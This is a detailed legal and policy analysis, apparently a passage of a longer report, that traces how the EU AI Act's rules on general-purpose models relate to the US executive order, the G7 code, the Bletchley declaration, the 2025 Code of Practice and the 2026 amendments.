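Two other resemblances to the declaration have older EU sources. The declaration refers to "highly capable general-purpose AI models", and the EU replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" in the same month. But the Council of the European Union had written about general-purpose AI *systems* since December 2022, so the negotiators didn't need to take "general-purpose" from the declaration. The declaration also attributes the danger partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood". The Council's November draft describes models whose outputs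 "may not be known and understood" at release, but the Presidency had already made this point on 17 October, two weeks before the summit.

### Two definitions that resemble the US order

The US order and the EU drafts of 28 November and 6 December define a floating-point operation in the same 35 words. The definition, as published in the Federal Register (2023), begins "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" and goes on to describe how computers store such numbers. Two drafters working separately are very unlikely to have written the same 35 words, although the description of the numbers resembles ones in ordinary reference works.

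The draft that introduced the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP also introduced the order's definition of the unit. Someone working on the EU's compute rule evidently had the order's text, so the order is the most likely source of the figure too. This is an inference, because the drafters could have found the figure elsewhere and used the order only for the definition.

The definition is now Article 3(67) of the AI Act, so it has outlived the US order.

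The reference to self-supervision is less reliable evidence of US influence, although three texts on their own could suggest that the EU took the idea from Washington. The Parliament's definition in June did not mention self-supervision. The US order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires that the model "is trained on broad data; generally uses self-supervision". Four weeks after the order was published, the EU's November draft definition of general-purpose models contained the words "including when trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale".

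However, both sides could draw on an older definition from Stanford researchers, who popularised the term "foundation model" in 2021 and defined such models by their broad training data and their use of self-supervision on a large scale. The EU text includes the words "at scale", which the order's definition does not, so EU drafters can't have taken the whole phrase from the order. The Parliament had also used those words before the order existed, in a definition that began "trained on broad data at scale", according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The simplest explanation is that American and European drafters both relied, directly or indirectly, on Stanford's definition.

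The two texts also differ on self-supervision, which the US order lists among the usual features of a covered model and the EU text mentions only as an example of how a developer might train one. The rest of the EU definition originated mostly within the EU. On 6 December the drafters added that a model must display "significant generality", which resembles the Parliament's phrase "designed for generality of output". They also corrected the Parliament's "distinctive tasks" to "distinct tasks" in the article, but left the old wording in the recitals.

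### The duties in the two drafts

The drafts of 28 November and 6 December distributed duties differently. The Presidency described the first as containing "only very limited obligations". The second placed fewer duties on ordinary models and more on upper-tier models.

| Duty | 28 November | 6 December | Older EU source | International counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | All models | Upper tier | Parliament's Article 28b; October plan | White House commitments and G7 code |
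| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Upper tier | Upper tier, now including risks from development | October plan | G7 code |
| Carry out adversarial testing | No duty | Upper tier | October plan | White House commitments and G7 code; reporting of results under the US order |
| Report serious incidents | Upper tier | Upper tier | Commission's 2021 proposal, for high-risk systems | G7 code |
| Protect the model against cyberattacks | Upper tier | Upper tier | Parliament's Article 28b | White House commitments and G7 code; reporting under the US order |
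| Report energy use | A question to governments | Upper tier | Parliament's Article 28b | General mention of climate effects in the G7 code |

The EU's own earlier proposals are enough to explain the duty to evaluate models. The Parliament's Article 28b, adopted in June 2023, already required developers to assess their models with methods such as evaluation by independent experts. *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, an analysis of the May version by the law firm Fieldfisher, describes the first duty as demonstrating certain results through "appropriate design, testing" and other steps. Fieldfisher thought the whole article was so demanding that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the EU market. In October, the Presidency proposed a milder form of evaluation, with standard benchmarks for all foundation models. The November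 draft's "standardised protocols and tools" follow naturally from that proposal.

The drafters then limited evaluation to the upper tier. This brought the EU text closer to the G7 code, which addresses only the most advanced systems, but it also reduced the burden on smaller European developers. Three large member states had objected to that burden in November, and their opposition explains the change better than the G7 code does.

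#### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing appears at first to be the clearest case of a duty that came from abroad. The White House commitments, the G7 code and the US order all deal with it, and the December draft includes a duty to do it that the November draft lacked.

The dates count against this explanation. The Presidency had already proposed red-teaming on 17 October, before the G7 published its code, and Akin reported that its plan of 7 November still included "adversarial evaluations". The duty then disappeared from the draft of 28 November, when the G7 code and the US order had been public for four weeks. If the negotiators had required adversarial testing because of these texts, the duty would have stayed in that draft. It is more likely that the Presidency dropped it while France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules, and that somebody restored it from earlier EU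 plans in the final bargaining.

An apparent mistake in the December draft suggests how this happened. The draft requires adversarial testing "in addition to or as part of" the duty in Article C(1)(a). That article covers technical documentation in the December draft, but it covered model evaluation in the 28 November text. Someone probably wrote the clause under the old numbering, and nobody updated the reference when evaluation moved to Article D. The final law supports this reading, since *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes adversarial testing part of model evaluation.

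The wording does not clearly show which text influenced the AI Act. "Adversarial testing" appears in the White House commitments, in the promise to publish test results, but the G7 drafters replaced it with "red-teaming" in the equivalent passage. The EU phrase is therefore closer to the White House text than to the G7 code. But it is also close to the "adversarial evaluations" of the Spanish proposal, and AI researchers used all of these terms.

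International agreement may still have made the duty easier to accept. At Bletchley on 2 November, France, Germany and Italy were among the governments that accepted the need for rigorous assessment of new frontier models, according to the UK government's statement. They would have found it awkward to call testing unreasonable a month later. However, no public record shows that anyone used this argument in the last trilogue.

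The White House commitments, the G7 code and the October plan all provided for outside testers. The EU duty is weaker on this point, because neither the December draft nor the article in the final law requires a developer to use them.

#### Incidents, cybersecurity and labels

Incident reporting is more likely to reflect outside influence. The October plan did not require providers of foundation models to report incidents, but the EU draft of 28 November, four weeks after the G7 code called for incident reporting, required upper-tier providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. The US order can't be the source because its Section 4.2 does not require developers to report accidents or misuse after release.

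But the Commission's 2021 proposal already required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Extending this rule to powerful models was an obvious step once the negotiators had decided to regulate them. The EU draft, like the 2021 proposal and unlike the G7 code, uses the word "serious". The G7 code may have prompted the extension, but the duty follows European legal practice.

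Article 28b already required an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but the November draft covers both the model and its "physical infrastructure". The G7 code combines cybersecurity with physical security for servers and model weights, and the US order calls for reports on "physical and cybersecurity measures". These texts may have helped shift attention from making a model resist manipulation to protecting the machines and files behind it. However, the EU drafters did not copy their wording, and anyone thinking about how to protect a valuable model would have considered physical security.

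The rules on labelling AI-generated content combine elements of the international texts and the Commission's 2021 proposal. In November the EU draft required model providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, "as far as this is technically feasible". That condition resembles the G7 code's "where technically feasible", and the idea of having developers insert a technical mark may well have come from the G7 code or the White House commitments. But the draft described the content as "artificially generated or manipulated", a phrase from the Commission's 2021 rule on deepfakes. In December, the drafters moved the duty to Article 52, which already contained that rule.

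### Von der Leyen's speech at Bletchley

EU officials also presented their own plans abroad. At Bletchley on 2 November, Commission President von der Leyen proposed a framework with four "pillars" for managing the risks of very complex AI (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). Each pillar has a counterpart in the EU drafts of the following weeks.

The first pillar was an independent scientific community with the money and computing power to evaluate AI, and the EU drafts include a scientific panel. The second was a set of internationally accepted procedures for testing safety, and the drafts require evaluation with standardised protocols. The third was for developers to report and follow up "every significant incident" caused by errors or misuse, much like the drafts' duty to report serious incidents. The fourth was an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers". In the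 drafts, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Office can move that model into the upper tier.

Most of this, from standard benchmarks to scientific warnings, was already in the Presidency's note of 17 October. Von der Leyen was therefore presenting a European plan to an international audience, and she was fairly open about it. She told the summit that the proposed AI Office could oversee the most advanced models "in the logic of the 4-pillar framework", and offered the office's cooperation to the new British and American safety institutes.

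Incident reporting is the exception. Von der Leyen compared it to aviation, where airlines and investigators learn from every error and publish the results. The duty was in the EU draft 26 days after her speech, and the Commission had circulated its own compromise text in between. She may have been announcing a duty her officials were already drafting. She also said the debate in the Hiroshima Process had made it clearer "what is needed", and the G7 had published its own call for incident reporting three days before her speech. The same Commission officials could have worked on all three texts. If so, it makes little sense to look for a single direction of influence.

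The other governments show little sign of having adopted her framework at Bletchley. They had published their declaration the day before she spoke, and it mentions neither incident reports nor alerts. It does support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, which overlaps with her first pillar, but the British hosts had their own reasons to promote such a network. The speech therefore shows only that Brussels was trying to influence others.

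### Duties specific to the EU

The copyright rules take nothing from the American texts and little from the G7 code. A 2019 EU directive allows authors and publishers to bar companies from using their works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Both drafts require every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for identifying and respecting these refusals. A recital in the December draft applies the duty wherever the training took place, so that no company could gain an advantage in the EU by training under laxer copyright law elsewhere. The G7 code only encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyright, and the reporting duties in the US order do not cover it.

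The duty to publish a summary of training data came from the Parliament. In June, it wanted developers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyright-protected training data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *European Union AI Amendments Approved*, 2023). The November and December drafts keep that phrase but extend it to all training content. Under a recital the Parliament proposed, developers could list their main data collections and describe other sources in prose. The G7 code lists transparency as one possible way to manage data but does not call for developers to publish what they used.

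Energy reporting also began with the Parliament, whose Article 28b would have required developers to make it possible to measure a model's energy use. On 28 November the Presidency asked governments only whether they could accept energy measurements in future codes of practice for the upper tier. Eight days later, the draft required upper-tier providers to record and report their known or estimated energy consumption, which they could base on the computing resources used if no standard was available. The final Act made energy use part of a model's technical documentation. The G7 code refers only in general terms to managing "environmental and climate impacts".

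The EU's December draft exempts models whose weights and architecture are public from most of the duties, unless they are in the upper tier. Developers of exempt models would still have to publish the training-data summary, and the drafters had left the copyright policy in brackets as unsettled. Neither the G7 code nor the US order's reporting duty has a comparable exemption. Developers of very large models had to report to the US government on the same terms whether their models were open or private.

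The Act differs most from the international texts in enforcement. On the night of the deal, the EU's internal market commissioner said that the Act's enforcement system and "tough penalties" set it apart from the "many voluntary frameworks around the world" (Breton, 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

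## Does following the G7 code count as compliance with the AI Act?

No, a developer that follows the G7 code is not presumed to comply with the AI Act, and the Act never mentions the code by name. Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to take "international approaches" into account when it organises the drafting of the EU's own code of practice. The G7 code can influence what the EU expects of companies, but only through the EU code.

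The G7's code of conduct is a set of recommendations without legal force, whereas a code of practice under the AI Act describes how companies can meet their existing legal duties. A company that refuses to sign the code of practice still has those duties. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes instead of binding rules for models, but the compromise kept the codes and backed them with binding rules.

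### The codes clauses in the two drafts

In October, the Presidency planned a voluntary code in addition to the duties on very capable models. By 28 November, it had made codes the main way to meet those duties. In a note published by the Council of the European Union, it told governments that companies would comply with them "through codes of practice", which would also cover the transparency duties for all models. The Presidency wrote that it had taken account of the "most recent feedback from the delegations". The three governments had circulated their non-paper ten days earlier, so the Presidency probably gave codes this prominence partly to win them over.

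The clauses then changed considerably in eight days, and a little more before the law was final.

| Question | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do international approaches come in? | In the duty of upper-tier providers to help draw up codes | In an instruction to the AI Office | Same as 6 December |
| Does following a code give a presumption of conformity? | Yes, if the Commission has approved the code | No, only a harmonised standard does | No, only a harmonised standard does |
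| What can a company outside the code do? | Show other adequate means, including self- or co-regulatory instruments | Show other adequate means, for the Commission's approval | Follow a harmonised standard, or show other adequate means for the Commission's assessment |
| What happens if there is no adequate code? | No provision | The Commission may step in with implementing acts | The Commission may set common rules |

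Article D of the November draft required the most powerful developers to "engage with the Commission" to help draw up codes, "taking into account international approaches". Companies such as OpenAI and Google could have used this clause to argue that the European code should stay close to the G7's. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December dropped the duty and moved the reference to international approaches to Article E, which covers the AI Office's work on codes. Under this proposal, developers could stay out of the drafting without breaking the law, and the AI Office would decide which international approaches mattered.

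Neither draft defines "international approaches". The same phrase introduces Recital 110's list of risks, which the drafters copied mostly from the G7 code. That recital first appears in the December draft, so by then at least, the drafters almost certainly had the G7 code in mind when they used the phrase.

#### The self-regulatory option

The November draft also gave the G7 code its best chance of counting towards compliance. A company that did not follow an approved code of practice could show the Commission other adequate means of compliance, "including adherence to relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". In self-regulation an industry writes and enforces its own rules, while in co-regulation a public authority sets the aims or supervises the results. The G7 code fits neither description perfectly, because governments wrote it and nobody supervised it. But a company's public promise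 to follow it could plausibly have qualified, as could the White House commitments.

Even then, as well as making the promise, the company would have had to convince the Commission that the instrument was "relevant" and the means of compliance "adequate". The clause therefore fell well short of the self-regulation the three governments had asked for.

The December draft no longer mentions self- or co-regulatory instruments. No public document explains who removed the reference or why, though the Parliament had the clearest reason to remove it. The remaining phrase, "alternative adequate means of compliance", is broad enough for a company to cite its work under the G7 code as evidence, but the text no longer gives such instruments as an example.

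The Act still provides for purely voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95, which comes from Article 69 of the Commission's 2021 proposal. The non-paper had wanted to use Article 69 as a pattern for foundation models, but the negotiators kept voluntary codes for lower-risk systems, as the Commission had proposed, and did not extend them to these models.

#### Who gets a presumption of conformity

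Under a presumption of conformity, an authority must treat a company that meets a particular standard as having met the corresponding legal duty, unless there is evidence to the contrary. In November, the Presidency offered this presumption to companies that followed an approved code of practice. By 6 December, only a harmonised standard could provide it. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that one of the European standards bodies draws up at the Commission's request. The EU has relied on such standards for decades in its product-safety laws, so this change brought the rules on models into line with the rest of the Act.

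After that change, the EU's own code of practice gave no presumption of compliance either, and it would have been strange to grant one to a looser code written outside the EU. Nobody drafted a clause recognising compliance with the G7 code, although the drafters were willing to recognise compliance with other EU laws. Under a recital in the November draft, a model built into a very large online platform would be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, because the platform already had to manage systemic risks under the DSA. The presumption would not apply to significant risks that the DSA did not cover.

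The procedure for the codes also came from the DSA, whose Article 45 covers voluntary codes of conduct for online platforms. Article E of the AI Act drafts repeats several of Article 45's provisions almost word for word, including the requirement to consider "the needs and interests of all interested parties" and the rule that performance indicators should reflect participants' different sizes. The G7 code has no similar provisions because the G7 left monitoring for later. The international texts could therefore affect the content of a European code, but the EU already had its own procedure for writing and supervising one.

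The December draft added an incentive to finish the code. If a code was not ready in time, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set detailed rules for the same duties through implementing acts, which bind every provider. The non-paper had proposed only possible later sanctions if self-regulation failed.

### The final wording

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the final law, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, cover how providers can demonstrate compliance. Under Article 53(4), all providers of general-purpose models "may rely on codes of practice within the meaning of Article 56" to do so "until a harmonised standard is published". Meeting a European harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". Providers that use neither route "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means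 of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Article 55(2) repeats these rules for the additional duties of providers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 56(1), the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate the drawing up of codes of practice", again "taking into account international approaches". The European Commission's *Recital 116* page shows that this instruction also covers reviewing and adapting codes, so later G7 work could affect later versions.

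The December draft required the Commission's "approval" of a company's alternative means of compliance, but the final text requires only its "assessment". Approval suggests that a company must wait for permission, whereas the Commission can assess a company's methods without formally clearing them. The change gives companies more freedom but less certainty, because a developer using its own methods may learn only during an investigation that the Commission considers them inadequate.

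The phrase "taking into account" requires the AI Office to consider international texts, but the Office can depart from any of them. The phrase also gives companies no right to have a G7 practice accepted.

A developer that followed every recommendation in the G7 code would still not fully comply with the AI Act. It would also need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, and it would have to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give specified information to companies that build on its model. The G7 code is most useful for the Act's upper-tier duties on testing, risk, incidents and security, where its recommendations overlap with the Act.

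### The Code of Practice of July 2025

The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of early May, which was set at nine months after the Act entered into force. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three earlier drafts, which the experts published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a much longer one on safety and security for the upper tier.

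The experts acknowledged the instruction about international approaches in their drafts. CSIS, an American think tank, noted in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the first draft referred to this principle several times. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts listed "international approaches (as specified in Article 56(1) AI Act)" among their influences, along with research on AI governance, industry practice and the experience of providers. The G7 code was thus one of many sources, and this general acknowledgement doesn't show which provisions came from it.

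CSIS also wrote that the AI Act itself "is inspired by" the G7 code. That is a fair description of the risk list in Recital 110 but too broad for the whole law, which the Commission proposed two and a half years before the G7 published its code.

#### Risk identification

The G7 code lists risks for testers to consider, while the safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for the companies that sign it. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. They must then look for any other systemic risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

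Weapons and cyberattacks are also on the G7 list, loss of control is related to its item on self-replication, and manipulation overlaps with its item on disinformation. The European code is narrower than the G7's on bias, which is on the G7 list and in Recital 110 but is not one of these four risks. A signatory has to deal with bias under this chapter only if it concludes that bias is a systemic risk of its model.

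The European code is much stricter than the G7 code about deciding when a risk is too great. Its signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, using measurable levels where possible, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed those limits. The G7 code has no comparable method. Under the European code, the company makes the first judgement, and the AI Office can examine its reasoning.

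#### External evaluation

The G7 code recommends both internal and independent external testing. The AI Act mentions external testing as an option but doesn't require it, because the negotiators dropped that part of the Presidency's October plan. The Code of Practice restored the requirement for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. These companies must have qualified independent evaluators test an upper-tier model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

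There are two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searched for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The second exception exists because few organisations can test the most advanced models for dangers such as biological weapons.

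External evaluation is the best example of a G7 recommendation that the Act leaves optional but the code of practice requires of its signatories. The code of practice revived this idea from 2023 after the negotiators had decided not to make it a legal duty. The experts didn't necessarily take it from the G7, since the White House commitments and the EU's own October plan also contained it.

The EU's Code of Practice "does not create legally binding obligations", as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. It serves as guidance on existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". But signatories have to arrange external tests that the Act leaves optional, which raises the question of whether the code adds to their legal duties. The usual answer is that external testing is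 one good way to meet the general duty to evaluate a model, and that a company can choose another way by not signing. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

#### Incident reporting

The G7 code's recommendations on recording and sharing information about incidents set no deadlines. The Act requires upper-tier providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice turns this phrase into a timetable for the first report:

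- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines are much closer to European rules on product safety and cybersecurity than to the G7 code.

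### The OECD's reporting framework

The OECD launched its reporting framework for the G7 code on 7 February 2025, about five months before the Commission received the Code of Practice. Participation is voluntary and open to any organisation that develops advanced AI systems. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, many Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, and some much smaller organisations.

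Participants complete a questionnaire whose seven sections cover the eleven actions of the G7 code. In the first five, they describe how they identify and evaluate risks, manage those risks and protect their systems, inform the public, organise internal governance and incident management, and mark AI-generated content. The last two cover safety research and work on global problems. Participants answer most questions with a description, so an organisation can say that it does not follow a practice and still complete the form. The OECD publishes the answers online.

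Nobody verifies the answers, and the OECD does not audit the organisations, test their models or rule on whether they follow the code. Because the answers are published, researchers, customers and competitors can compare companies' statements, and a false statement could damage a company's reputation. Publicity was also the main safeguard behind the White House commitments of 2023.

A signatory of the European code's safety and security chapter sends the AI Office a report on each upper-tier model, including details it would not want to publish. An OECD report is public and describes an organisation's general practices. A company can reuse material from one in the other, particularly its account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities. But an OECD report contains too little about any single model to replace the European one, and Articles 53, 55 and 56 give it no legal status.

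The EU could have formally linked the G7 code to the AI Act when it amended the Act in July 2026, but the amended provision on codes of practice does not mention the G7 code or the OECD framework. For now, any alignment has to come through the old instruction in Article 56(1), for example when the AI Office reviews the Code of Practice.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but enforcement starts later. According to IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from 2 August 2026 and against models that were on the market before August 2025 from 2 August 2027.

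The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can impose the Act's fines. These powers apply whether or not the company has signed the Code of Practice.

Signing the EU's code of practice affects how the Commission enforces the Act. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 1 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that finding allows providers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the code. A company that has not signed must explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments made in a code of practice when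 it sets a fine. The Act gives no such weight to promises made under the G7 code.

A company can sign only part of the code, but it loses these advantages for the chapters it leaves out. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the start-ups whose interests France and Germany had defended in 2023, both signed.

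Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assessed a code of practice together, and the Commission could then approve it through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed the option of approval and gave the assessment to the Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". National governments lost their vote on an implementing act and their equal part in the assessment, but they still advise through the Board.

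The lawmakers justified this in a recital by citing the "limited legal effect" of codes of practice, which "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital removes any remaining doubt that the EU's own code grants no such presumption, and makes it even harder to argue that the G7 code grants one.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that, after the amendment, Article 53(4) still refers to providers that "do not adhere to an approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving a code no longer exists. The recital indicates that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough. It also names Article 54(2) as the second provision on which providers can rely, but the lawmakers almost certainly meant Article 55(2), because Article 54 is about companies' authorised representatives in the EU.

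The amendments to the AI Act kept the Commission's power to replace an inadequate code with common rules. They also gave the AI Office more work, including sole supervision of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same corporate group, and a recital calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. In early October 2026 the enforcement powers over models were only two months old, so the AI Office has had little time to show how it will treat a developer that does not sign the Code of Practice and offers its record under the G7 code as evidence of compliance.
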